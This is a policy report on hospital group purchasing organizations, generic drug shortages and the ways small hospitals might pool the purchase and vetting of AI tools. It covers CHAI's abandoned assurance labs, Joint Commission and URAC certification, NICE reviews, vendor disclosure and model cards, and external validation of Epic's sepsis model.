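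Bundles work in much the same way across products. The GPOs told GAO that they bundled only related items, such as heart stents with the balloons and catheters used to place them. One GPO said in 2010 that its rule against bundling unrelated products had led it to turn down some bundles that could have lowered members' prices.

Members sometimes ask for long contracts. Hospitals asked one GPO for longer terms on intravenous pumps because changing pumps every three years was difficult, and a manufacturer cited the time and money hospitals spend training staff on each brand. Another GPO had signed a seven-year contract for laboratory analyzers and the chemicals they use.

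The people GAO interviewed disagreed about whether these contracting practices discourage new products. One expert argued that manufacturers won't develop a product if they need a GPO contract to succeed and believe they can't get one. The GPOs replied that their contracts let them add innovative products at any time, though a supplier had said in 2010 that GPOs rarely used those clauses.

### Whether GPO contracts lower prices

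GAO searched ten years of literature for data on whether paying GPOs through suppliers' fees affects prices, and found one relevant study. That study, by the economists Robert Litan and Hal Singer and a colleague, concluded that prices would fall if the legal exemption that permits the fees were repealed. According to the health policy blog Health Populi, an earlier version of the study examined 8,100 purchases of medical devices between 2001 and 2010 and found that hospitals that looked beyond the GPO price could have saved an average of 10%, and as much as 18% in 2010.

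The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which has long opposed GPOs, paid for the data. The design also has a weakness, because a hospital is most likely to seek other offers when it suspects that the GPO price is poor. Even a large saving on those purchases doesn't show what hospitals would have paid without GPOs, since a rival bidder could use the GPO price as the figure to beat.

A literature review by the Healthcare Supply Chain Association (HSCA), the GPOs' trade body, put the savings from group purchasing at 10% to 18%, according to the trade journalist Jacqueline LaPointe. This estimate is almost the same size as the one above but in the opposite direction, and an industry with an interest in the answer was involved in both.

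Leroy Schwarz and Joice Hu, two professors at Purdue University, used game theory to study the question. According to HSCA's *GPOs Decrease Costs for Hospitals and Other Healthcare Providers* (2011), they concluded that the fees don't change hospitals' total purchasing costs and that GPOs help small providers most. Their model is a useful reply to the claim that fees must raise prices, but it can only show what would happen if its assumptions held.

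The best price data concern hospital mergers. *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, by Craig, Grennan and Swanson, used detailed records of hospitals' supply purchases from 2009 to 2015. Acquired hospitals saved 1.9% on average, and their acquirers had no significant savings. Joining a much bigger buyer may have saved hospitals little because nearly all US hospitals already bought through GPOs, which could have captured most of the benefit of size. Or size may bring little benefit unless the buyers agree to use the same product. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

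Lawton Burns and Allison Briggs of the Wharton School found that hospitals still rely on GPOs to save money, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. That reliance doesn't show that GPO prices are lower, and GPO customers may benefit unequally. The Senate Special Committee on Aging has credited GPOs with letting small providers pay the same prices as larger health systems. But in GAO's 2010 report, four of the six hospitals and all five suppliers said that GPO customers also negotiate directly with suppliers, and most said that these negotiations start from the GPO price. A large system can bargain down from there, but a 20-bed hospital may have to accept that price, though it is probably still better off than it would be alone.

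A few GPOs now do most of this bargaining. In 2008, members of the six largest bought $108.7 billion of goods through them. Vizient, the largest, now reports $156 billion in annual purchases under its contracts and says that more than two-thirds of the country's acute care providers are its customers. Inflation and mergers account for part of the growth. Wosińska and Frank (2023), in *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*, put Vizient's share of hospital beds at 37%, Premier's at 28% and HealthTrust's at 15%. More recent data from Definitive Healthcare, a commercial data firm, still show Vizient and Premier with more than 60% between them. Vizient's share is larger by its own customer count, perhaps because many hospitals use more than one GPO.

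Hospitals can switch GPOs, which gives GPOs a reason to keep prices down, but switching is expensive. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, told GAO that they received complaints about GPOs every year but lacked the data to investigate them rigorously. The agency had taken no enforcement action against GPOs in the previous ten years.

### Low prices and drug shortages

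Critics also accuse GPOs of the opposite fault, pushing generic drug prices so low that manufacturers can't supply the drugs reliably. Both criticisms could be true, since the study that found GPO prices too high covered medical devices, while shortages mostly affect cheap generics. The number of US drugs in shortage reached a record 323 in early 2024 (Lyons, 2026, *Drug Supply Shortages*) and was down to 227 in the second quarter of 2026 (Jeffries, 2026, *5 new drugs in shortage*).

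Generic injectable drugs made up 62% of the FDA's shortage list in January 2023. They include saline, morphine and many cancer drugs. Wosińska and Frank, economists at the Brookings Institution, trace the shortages to how hospitals buy these drugs. A hospital sees two versions of the same injectable as identical, and it can't easily find out which factory made each one, because the FDA treats that information as confidential. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, pays a set amount for most hospital stays, so the hospital keeps whatever it saves on drugs. Pharmacists told Wosińska and Frank that they would switch suppliers to save as little as $5,000.

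A GPO contract typically lasts one to three years and binds the manufacturer to a price, but it rarely guarantees that anyone will buy. A manufacturer that spends more on maintenance and quality control therefore can't raise its price or count on sales to cover the expense. Many factories run their lines around the clock, and a single line may make 20 or 30 products in a year. When mold or metal particles turn up in the drugs, the company may have to shut the line down.

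Other manufacturers often can't fill the gap, because they need FDA approval for both the product and the factory, and their own production lines may be full. About 20% of these drugs have only one generic manufacturer. Hospitals then worsen the shortage by ordering more than they need. Hospitals do lose money from shortages, but they lose much less than their patients do. An unpublished FDA analysis put the social cost of deaths from one 2011 shortage, of a drug for dangerously low blood pressure, at $13.7 billion, or more than $2 million per hospital. The extra staff time spent on all shortages costs each hospital about $66,000 a year.

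It's harder to say how much of this the GPOs cause. Economic Liberties' *Comment to the FTC and HHS on the Role of GPOs* (2024), from a group that campaigns against monopolies, blames them for pushing generic prices down and imposing inflexible terms on hospitals. It responded to an inquiry that the FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) opened in early 2024. The agencies asked whether concentration among GPOs and wholesalers discourages manufacturers from competing, whether it has harmed small and rural hospitals, and whether the GPOs' fees and their legal protection contribute to shortages. Neither agency appears to have published findings since.

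Congress has repeatedly taken up the subject but passed little legislation. Several drug shortage bills from 2023 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Sponsors have reintroduced one that would require manufacturers to warn of shortages earlier. According to HFMA's *Senate committee examines ways to strengthen the supply chain for hospital drugs* (2025), experts at a Senate hearing in October 2025 suggested better incentives for hospitals and changes to purchasing contracts. In May 2026, the Senate Special Committee on Aging wrote to Premier that buyers and patients had very little information about where generic drugs come from.

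The GPOs reply that they don't make drugs and that hospitals use their contracts voluntarily. A letter defending them in The Washington Times (2018) pointed out that the FDA has repeatedly named quality problems and barriers to new suppliers as the main causes of shortages. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of why manufacturers let quality slip. It is easier to give the GPOs credit for their practical help. A report for HSCA (2014) describes them tracking shortages, planning with members when a supply seems at risk, and warning manufacturers and distributors of problems. Some have also built stockpiles of the drugs they sell under their own labels. Premier has commented in detail on a Senate proposal that would include minimum purchase commitments, so at least one large GPO seems willing to discuss them.

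Independent research supports parts of the critics' case. *National and transnational drug shortages*, a comparison of public registers in Europe and the US, found that American shortages were unusually concentrated in generic injectables. Lyons describes a study of 104 supply disruptions between 2017 and 2021, in which 49% led to shortages in the US and 34% in Canada. Something about the American market seems to make disruptions more likely to cause shortages. Purchasing is a plausible cause, but neither comparison tested it.

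Evidence from China complicates the argument that low prices cause shortages. *The impact of drug shortages on drug prices* found no significant difference in price between drugs that went into shortage and drugs that didn't. *Development and validation of the nomogram*, a study on predicting hospital shortages, found that drugs bought through volume-based procurement had less than half the odds of a shortage. In this system, Chinese public buyers promise suppliers a quantity in return for a low price. The drugs chosen for it may already have been easier to supply, and the Chinese and American markets differ in many ways. Still, the result fits the idea that manufacturers can accept a low price if they can count on the orders.

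Civica Rx, a nonprofit that several large US health systems belong to, vets manufacturers and signs five-year contracts with them for fixed quantities at fixed prices, with six months of inventory. Its members have about a third of US hospital beds, but fewer than 10% of generic injectable sales go through it. Wosińska and Frank conclude that hospitals are reluctant to pay for reliability, and that a GPO that raised its contract prices to get more reliable supply would lose purchases to cheaper suppliers. This shifts much of the blame from GPOs to hospitals and the way insurers pay them.

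### Pooled contracts for AI

A group of small hospitals or school districts that buys AI together could run into the same problem. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an AI vendor won't run short the way a saline factory can. But the vendor can raise its price at renewal, retire the model, change it in an update or go out of business. If two hundred clinics use the same model to read X-rays, they may all miss the same kind of tumor.

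Many small hospitals already get their AI from the company that supplies their health record software. That company can bundle AI with the record system, and a rival that sells only AI would be at the same disadvantage as the newcomer with the better dressing. A pooled contract could weaken the record company's advantage by letting members buy AI separately, or strengthen it by offering a discount to members that buy everything from one company. Intermediaries should also be wary of the no-bid route for innovative products, because almost any AI vendor can describe its product as innovative.

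Awarding contracts to two vendors is a safeguard only if members can switch between them. To switch, a hospital would have to connect the second product to its record software and test it on its own patients, and a clinic with no technical staff won't do that for a product it isn't using. The intermediary could divide its members between the two vendors, so that both have enough business to stay, and test both products at a few typical sites before anyone needs to move. Contracts could require vendors to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, and to let members keep the old version for a period. They could also run for two or three years rather than seven, at least until members know how well the product performs over time.

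The harder problem is paying for qualities that buyers can't see. If the lowest bid wins, an AI vendor can spend less on testing in small hospitals or on support staff, much as drug manufacturers spent less on their factories. An intermediary can score bidders on testing and support and pay more for better quality. But a contract that includes proper testing will then cost more than a bare license for the same software, and a hospital short of money will be tempted to buy the license and rely on tests that other members paid for. Civica's experience suggests that many would. Members would probably need to commit their purchase volume before bidding starts, so that the intermediary can use those commitments to get better terms from the vendor.

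## What an AI vetting body can offer its members

A pooled contract can fix the price of an AI product and limit how the vendor changes it, but it doesn't show whether the product works. A vetting body could also test products, certify the organizations that use them, or get every vendor to disclose the same facts in the same form. American health care has tried all three since 2023. The most ambitious attempt, a national network of testing laboratories, collapsed after little more than a year.

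### What each service would do for one clinic

For the Oklahoma clinic with the AI ultrasound machine, a testing body would run the software on stored scans whose correct readings it already knows, then report how often the software is wrong and for which patients. An assurance lab, which is an independent laboratory, would do this against agreed standards before organizations buy a product. The clinic couldn't produce such evidence itself, but it would still need local validation, which means testing the software on its own patients and in its own routine. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, stressed the need for local validation at a conference, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

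A certifier checks whether a clinic has someone responsible for AI, keeps a list of its AI tools, and has staff who know what to do when one goes wrong. This may reveal something the clinic has neglected, but the certifier doesn't examine the ultrasound machine itself, so the clinic still has to choose and test it.

With standard disclosure, vendors answer questions that the vetting body writes. They usually do this in a model card, a short document stating what an AI system is for, how its developer tested it and what its known limits are. Often nobody checks the answers. A clinic's manager has to read the card and realize that good results on scans taken by specialists may not carry over to scans taken by the clinic's nurse.

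A body that negotiates contracts does roughly what a GPO does for drugs. Its staff review the vendor's price, finances and terms. The clinic pays less and is better protected if the vendor withdraws the software, but it must still decide whether it needs AI in its ultrasound.

These services vary widely in cost. Testing requires patient data, engineers and clinicians for every product, and more staff time whenever the product changes. By contrast, one committee can write a model card template in a few months. Services that cost the vetting body less generally leave more work for the clinic.

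### The plan for a national network of labs

In December 2023, Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues proposed the labs in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that health care had several sets of guidance on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way to get a model evaluated objectively and then reassessed once in use. The proposal came from the leadership of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups.

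Shah and colleagues also considered local labs, government labs, commercial labs, and helping developers test their products at each site, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Mayo Clinic Platform, the data and AI arm of CHAI founding member Mayo Clinic, described problems with two of these options in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* A local lab at every provider would put smaller hospitals at a disadvantage because they lack the resources of a large academic center, and labs run by big AI developers would raise ethical problems. The article also warned that a national network would approve algorithms that fall short in practice if it ignored how local providers work. So the planners had small hospitals in mind from the start and knew the main weakness of a central lab.

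Shah and colleagues suggested starting with a few labs that would try different approaches. CHAI planned a larger network. Its first chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 labs to open in 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, and promised to publish report cards on AI models in a public registry. Together, the labs were meant to cover the whole country's geography and patient mix. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* described a network of independent labs that CHAI would certify but not run. Elsewhere, CHAI said the labs would evaluate models before deployment, during implementation and while in use.

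Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the fullest account of what happened next, drawing on interviews with Anderson and comments from executives who spoke anonymously. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss the labs. They were still asking who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay to validate a model, how under-resourced organizations would get the results, and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

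It is hard to fund a vetting lab and also give everyone access to its results. A lab that published its results for free would have helped the Oklahoma clinic most, but it would have had little to sell to hospitals. A lab that charged for results would have served the hospitals that could pay, which are also the ones most able to test products themselves. State Medicaid agencies partly solved this problem for drugs by pooling money to commission comparative reviews, but those agencies have budgets and a legal duty to choose drugs. Small hospitals have no comparable body to pay on their behalf.

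### From testing products to managing them

CHAI gave up on the labs in early 2025, and Anderson now calls the plan a mistake. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that no single event ended it, but recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. CHAI concluded from such conversations that doctors and nurses were more interested in checking tools already in use than in testing them before purchase.

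That conclusion may depend on whom CHAI asked. A hospital that spends millions on oversight probably also has people who can test a product before buying it, so a testing lab would add little. The Oklahoma clinic has one or two AI tools and nobody to test them. CHAI's members also include community health centers, which may have told it the same thing, but the hospital in Anderson's example is a poor guide to what small ones need.

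CHAI (2025) had written a certification manual for outside service providers by April, but it did not announce a change of direction until June, and Anderson then described the difference as one of "naming conventions". The new plan was to certify companies that could help hospitals with AI and to call them assurance resource providers.

One of these, BeeKeeperAI, does something close to what a lab would have done. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supply patient data without names, and vendors run their heart failure models on it inside a secure system that lets the schools keep their data and the vendors keep their models secret. Because several vendors' models can run on the same patients' data, this could produce the side-by-side comparison that formulary committees often lack for drugs.

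Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that Anderson argued such partnerships would suit poorer health systems because they would bring the expertise and infrastructure together in one place. That is true of the computing, but not of the work on the data. CHAI explains that whoever holds the patient records must catalog them and attest that they meet the developer's requirements. A rural hospital without a data analyst can't easily do that, so its patients are likely to be missing from the results.

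The other companies in the first group sell quite different services. Signal1, for example, sells software that tracks a hospital's AI tools and can produce a CHAI model card as one of its reports. Mara Lederman, the company's co-founder, described customers whose processes break down as they go from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300, a problem that a clinic with one ultrasound machine doesn't have.

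By February 2026 CHAI was rebranding the program, and it told the companies to stop describing themselves as certified. It now runs a Partner Program instead, and Credo AI, a partner, explained the terms in a press release that April. Partners attest that they follow CHAI's recommended controls, and CHAI reviews the attestation with them. Organizations that use the partners' products should then verify the controls themselves before deployment. The labs were meant to spare small hospitals that kind of checking, but under the new program they have to do it themselves.

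Testing continues, and so does the need for it. The American Heart Association is working with a data company, Dandelion Health, on a lab that validates predictive AI for heart disease and related conditions. Limiting the lab to one area of medicine makes it more manageable, much as a formulary committee finds it easier to compare all the drugs of one type than to review whatever arrives. Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, said in December 2026 that the biggest obstacle for AI in health care is the lack of proof that the tools work, according to *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), an interview about programs in which companies try out AI under a state's supervision. Anderson was describing much the same gap three years after the JAMA proposal.

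### The Joint Commission's certification

In June 2025, CHAI announced its new direction and became a partner of the Joint Commission. The commission evaluates more than 23,000 health care organizations and programs (Joint Commission, 2025), so it can reach far more hospitals than 30 labs could have.

The two published guidance that September. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements:

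1. policies and a governance structure
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. confidential reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

Several recommendations suit a small hospital. The group in charge of AI doesn't have to be a new team, and its leader should have technology expertise, "ideally in AI if available". Hospitals should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. They can get monitoring from a vendor or add it to their existing quality work. During purchasing, they should ask how the vendor tested the tool and whether it will validate the tool on patients like theirs. A vendor may refuse to do that validation for a 20-bed hospital, though a large health system can insist on it.

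The certification followed in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas as governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating performance; and transparency, education and training. Any health care organization can apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Ken Grubbs, who runs the commission's accreditation and certification work, told Healthcare Dive that the commission expects some type of registry of the AI products in use, with a record of changes to them. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) adds that reviewers may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of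 AI, and may check how the organization tells patients about AI and obtains consent.

The certification shows that a hospital has a sensible process for managing AI, which is useful to its patients and perhaps to its insurers. It doesn't cover individual products, so the hospital learns nothing from it about which of two ultrasound systems is better.

The Joint Commission also let each hospital decide who sits on its governance group, after its staff considered places where one person does several jobs. During a field review, it asked organizations how much work the certification would involve and changed some requirements in response. Hospitals also partly decide the scope. Asked whether AI in laundry machines needs to go through governance, William Walders, the commission's digital chief, said it's up to the organization, though he would say no because a washing machine doesn't make clinical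 decisions.

This flexibility makes certification possible for a clinic, but it also makes the certificate harder to interpret. One hospital's governance group might be a data scientist, a pharmacist, a lawyer and two physicians, while another's might be just the chief operating officer, working on it part-time. Both could pass, much as a Chilean hospital could satisfy the health ministry with a formulary committee that rarely challenged anyone. The Joint Commission also looks at monitoring and training, so its certificate should show more than that a committee exists. But a small group without expertise can follow every step of a process and still accept whatever the vendor tells it.

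A few days before the launch, CHAI tried to help with this by publishing playbooks that set out baseline controls in eight areas, including how to manage outside vendors. A hospital that follows them should be well placed for certification. More than 100 care organizations contributed, including community health centers. HIT Consultant describes the playbooks as a response to earlier standards that assumed the money and staff of a leading academic center. A small hospital could use them without applying for the certificate, and that may be their main value.

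Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first to earn the certification in July 2026. It says it already had a formal AI governance structure, role-specific training and ongoing monitoring of its tools (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). Hughes (2026) reports that it had been refining that structure for years. One early certificate is little evidence of who will eventually apply, though it is no surprise that the first went to a large network with its own informatics chief. News reports of the launch mention no fee. A critical access hospital would need to know the fee and the staff hours involved before deciding whether to apply.

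### URAC and the radiologists

URAC, an accreditor whose clients range from small pharmacies to large insurers, launched its AI accreditation in September 2025 (URAC, 2025), nine months before the Joint Commission's certification. The accreditation offers one path for organizations that use AI and another for companies that develop it.

Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* describes the requirements for both groups. Users must explain how they will test and monitor AI in their own setting and make sure it suits their patients. Developers must describe their training data, their pre-release testing, how they handle a model whose performance drifts, and how they tell customers about its limits. URAC removes the applicant's name before an independent board reviews the application, which should keep size and reputation from swaying the board.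 Like the Joint Commission, URAC doesn't expect a community health center to have the same arrangements as an academic center. Shawn Griffin, its chief executive, said that reviewers would ask any organization how it vets, rates and monitors its tools, whether or not it has 27 full-time staff doing that work.

The developer path is more interesting for a small buyer because the vendor does the work and every customer can benefit. If the ultrasound company held URAC accreditation, the clinic would know that someone independent had looked at how the company tests its products, but not whether the software reads scans accurately. Griffin called the accreditation a "gold star" showing that an independent auditor had made sure that "this is trustworthy", while URAC states on its website that it doesn't certify the safety or effectiveness of AI systems. A busy clinic manager will probably notice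 the accreditation but miss that disclaimer.

URAC announced its first three accreditations in August 2026, almost a year after the launch. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) names Guidehealth, which sells population health services; RediMinds, an AI consultancy that also runs a center for resolving disputes; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy. None of them is a hospital. The review led RediMinds to write formal rules about employees using unvetted AI tools and about what data they may enter into public chatbots. A small hospital could use similar rules, and it doesn't need an accreditor to write them.

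The American College of Radiology already ran two AI programs, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. ARCH-AI recognizes facilities that attest to having the right governance, security and testing in place, and Assess-AI is a registry that tracks how AI tools perform in practice. On December 2, 2026, Jeffries (2026) reported in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the college is starting a full accreditation program to evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027. A specialist program could be a better fit than a general one for a clinic whose only AI is in its imaging equipment. A registry can also show how the same product performs at other sites, which a certificate for an organization cannot do.

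### Reviews by a purchasing organization

Vizient, the largest GPO, started a program for new products about twenty years before the current interest in AI. In its Innovative Technology Program, councils and task forces from member hospitals review products that suppliers submit, and successful suppliers may get an Innovative Technology contract or designation. Suppliers can also apply to demonstrate their products to clinicians and purchasing staff from Vizient's hospitals at an annual event. Vizient (2026) says that it has reviewed over 1,700 technologies since 2003, or about 75 a year.

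Of the programs described so far, this comes closest to combining clinical review with a contract. It also gives new products a way around the usual three-year contract cycle. The program covers medical equipment and technology in general, so not all of the 1,700 are AI tools. Vizient doesn't say how many passed, so outsiders can't tell how selective the councils are.

A Vizient manager described the designation as a sign of "strong potential" to solve practical problems. That is a reasonable standard for a council to apply to a new product, but it is lower than the one a good formulary committee applies to a drug. The reviewers also come from hospitals that can spare them. Clinicians from large hospitals may quickly spot a badly designed infusion pump but not think to ask whether an AI tool works with the older record software at a 20-bed hospital. A GPO that wanted to serve small members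 could reserve council seats for them and pay for staff to cover their shifts.

### Public reviewers, cities and schools

England has a public body that does much of what the American labs would have done. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which drugs and technologies are worth using. In 2023 it said hospitals could use nine AI products for outlining tumors and organs before radiotherapy while researchers collected more evidence, provided a health professional reviewed each outline. That year it also judged the evidence too thin for routine use of AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. In January 2025 it backed four AI products that help detect fractures.

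These decisions name products, which no American certificate does, and they can come with conditions, like a formulary restriction. A small hospital in England therefore starts from a short list, but it still has to pick one of the four fracture tools, connect it to its systems and collect data on its performance. The arrangement works partly because one public payer covers most care and pays for the reviews, so the question that people at the Las Vegas meeting couldn't answer hardly arises.

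American local governments have mostly chosen standard disclosure. The city of San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and other public agencies joined to share documents that few of them could have written alone. These include a set of standard contract terms and a fact sheet in which a vendor describes what its AI system does, how it was built and how well it performs. A town clerk can attach both to a request for bids without hiring a consultant. The fact sheet's usefulness depends on the vendor's answers, though, and a town with no technical staff will struggle to spot a weak one. If the agencies pooled the completed sheets and a larger city reviewed them, the form would be much more useful to small towns.

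For disclosure in health care, CHAI uses what it calls solution cards. CHAI says that 36 health systems and AI companies supported them when it previewed a public registry in June 2025. A standard form backed by many buyers also puts pressure on vendors. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, advises AI companies to expect questions about validation, bias and monitoring, and to prepare their documents. Once a vendor has written those answers for a large hospital, sending them to a small one takes almost no extra work.

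School districts' shared privacy contracts are a useful precedent. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts and state agencies, publishes a standard agreement on how software companies may use pupils' data. A company that signs it with one district can also sign a general offer, which lets other districts in the state accept the same terms. By signing, a district with two schools can get protections that a much larger one negotiated. The agreement covers privacy, not whether a tutoring program is effective. The same mechanism could extend to other terms, such as notice before a vendor changes its model.

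In July 2026 CHAI (2026) launched PULSE, which will pilot generative AI in ten state, local, tribal or territorial public health jurisdictions and then publish playbooks for the rest. It covers five uses, including translation and analyzing public comments. Nearly 40% of local health departments don't use AI but are interested in doing so, and the playbooks could keep them from repeating one another's mistakes. Because OpenAI and Anthropic donated the licenses, up to 2,000 seats in all, the pilots may show a department how to use these companies' products well, but they're unlikely to show whether it should have bought a different product or none at all.

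### Which services resemble the drug intermediaries

The table matches each type of AI vetting to the part of the drug system it most resembles. Certification is the hardest to place because it is more like the accreditation rule that made hospitals set up formulary committees than like the committees' own work.

| Type of vetting | Example | Closest counterpart for drugs | What a small member still has to do |
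|---|---|---|---|
| Testing products | American Heart Association lab; BeeKeeperAI | Formulary committee: the monograph, without the vote | Decide whether to buy; test on its own patients |
| Recommending products | NICE | Formulary committee: the review, the decision and the restrictions | Choose from the short list; install and monitor |
| Certifying users | Joint Commission; URAC's user path | Formulary committee: the rule that a hospital must have one | Find, compare, test and monitor every product |
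| Accrediting developers | URAC's developer path | GPO: minimum requirements for suppliers | Find out whether the particular product works |
| Standardizing disclosure | Model cards; GovAI Coalition fact sheet | Formulary committee: the manufacturer's dossier | Judge whether the vendor's answers are true and relevant |
| Negotiating contracts | Standard student privacy agreement | GPO: the contract | Decide whether it needs the product; test and monitor |
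| Reviewing and contracting | Vizient's Innovative Technology Program | GPO, with some of a formulary committee's clinical review | Check that the product suits a small site; test and monitor |

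## Judging the evidence for an AI system on behalf of many sites

Most of the American services described so far don't give a small hospital an independent judgment of one product for one use, as a good monograph does for a formulary committee. A vetting body could supply this in six steps: define the use, get disclosures from the vendor, grade the published studies, test the product on independent data, decide what each site must check for itself, and record which version it reviewed.

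### Defining the use

A vendor may advertise the Oklahoma clinic's ultrasound machine as having AI-powered imaging, a claim too vague to test. Suppose the reviewer instead writes that a nurse with two days' training will scan adults who are short of breath, the software will estimate how well the heart is pumping, and a doctor will use the estimate to decide who should see a cardiologist that week. A study in which specialists took the scans now counts for much less. The description also means the software has to do better than a doctor who uses a stethoscope and refers any patient they are unsure about.

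The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from an industry coalition that advises the US government, includes a template for justifying a use of AI, definitions of risk levels, and questions for vendors. A vetting body could fill in the template once for each common use, and members could check whether their own use matches. A clinic that wanted to scan pregnant women with a machine reviewed for a different use would see that the review didn't apply.

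### What the vendor should disclose

The Health AI Partnership, a collaborative coordinated from Duke University, publishes a free framework for vendor disclosures. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework*, the framework has five domains. The last column gives examples of questions the ultrasound clinic might have.

| Domain | What the vendor should disclose | A question for the ultrasound company |
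|---|---|---|
| System capabilities and intended use | What the system does, how people use it and whom it affects | Is it suitable for a nurse working without a specialist? |
| System performance and compliance | Performance measures, possible biases, risks and regulatory status | How often did it miss a weak heart when nurses took the scans? |
| Data stewardship | Security, data quality, secondary uses of the data and how long the vendor keeps it | Will the company train its next model on our patients' scans? |
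| Integration requirements | Technical prerequisites, staff time, timetable and total cost | Does it connect to our record software, and who pays for that? |
| Lifecycle management | Support, monitoring and maintenance after installation | Who will warn us before the software changes? |

A large company may never reply to a small clinic that sends it these questions, but it will probably reply to a body that asks on behalf of 200 clinics, and that body has to ask only once.

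CHAI's model card is much shorter. Mark Sendak, who helped develop the Duke framework, argues that model cards give front-line clinicians a useful summary, but that people buying and installing a system need far more detail. Sendak now runs a company that is building a marketplace of proven AI products, so he would benefit from more demanding buyers. His argument still seems right, since a card has no section on total cost or on what the vendor does with a clinic's data.

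The card adds a standard way to report test results. The template that CHAI (2024) published for comment has space for results on usefulness, fairness and safety. For each, the developer states the goal, the result and how to interpret it, describes the data, and names the type of test. An internal test uses patients from the same population as the training data, an external test uses a different population, and a local test uses data from the same health system or institution. CHAI uses "prospective" for a test done before real-world use, although medical researchers usually use the word for a study that follows patients forward in time.

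A reviewer should probably check the type of test first. An excellent internal result is weak evidence about how the software will perform at a new clinic, because it may have learned patterns specific to the hospitals where it was trained. CHAI's instructions also call for the name of whoever ran any external test, the settings where the developer advises against using the product, and the version of any underlying general-purpose model. In November 2026, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still described the card as a draft, although anyone can now read completed cards in a public registry. CHAI's example card is for Aidoc software that flags suspected brain bleeds on CT scans.

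CHAI says the card doesn't replace independent evaluation. The same caution applies to the disclosures that federal rules required from January 2025 for AI distributed by health record companies. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from the Duke institute that coordinates the partnership, puts the number of required items at 31. A vendor can fill in all 31 honestly and still have a product that works badly in a 20-bed hospital.

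### Raising the standard with the risk

A reviewer can't test everything equally hard, and doesn't need to. Reviewers should require stronger evidence the more an error could hurt a patient and the less likely anyone is to notice it. A reporting checklist from CHAI (2025) has separate assessments of clinical risk and of the effect on the population. Its clinical risk levels come from a 2014 framework, written by an international group of medical device regulators, that ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output determines care.

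Scheduling is near the bottom of such a scale. Epic sells a tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that clinics can double-book those slots. Its accuracy is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient who misses an appointment than to a random patient who keeps one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.77. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled two outside studies and found 0.62. The larger study, with more than 92,000 patients, found 0.58.

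A clinic that relied on that tool would often double-book the wrong people, who would then wait longer. That is unfair to them but rarely dangerous, and the clinic can discover the errors within a month by comparing the predictions with who came. But if software clears an image as healthy and nobody else looks at it, the patient may be the first to discover the error. A vetting body could adopt minimum standards like the following.

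| Use | Likely harm from an error | Evidence before recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting missed appointments | A patient waits because the clinic double-booked | Vendor disclosures; members compare a month of predictions with who came |
| Drafting visit notes | A wrong dose enters the record | Clinicians check a sample of drafts against the recorded visits |
| Alerting staff to sepsis | Staff miss a case, or stop reading the alerts | Independent studies at several hospitals, with results for each; a trial run at each new site with alerts hidden from staff |
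| Clearing eye images so that no person reads them | A patient loses sight to a treatable disease | A test on independent images against standards set in advance; follow-up of patients whom the software cleared |

Requiring the strongest evidence may keep a tool from the places with the fewest alternatives. A hospital with no radiologist at night might reasonably accept software with weaker evidence, because otherwise nobody would read the scan until morning. The reviewer could recommend the software for that setting only, much as NICE attaches conditions to its approvals.

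### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when outside researchers tested it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

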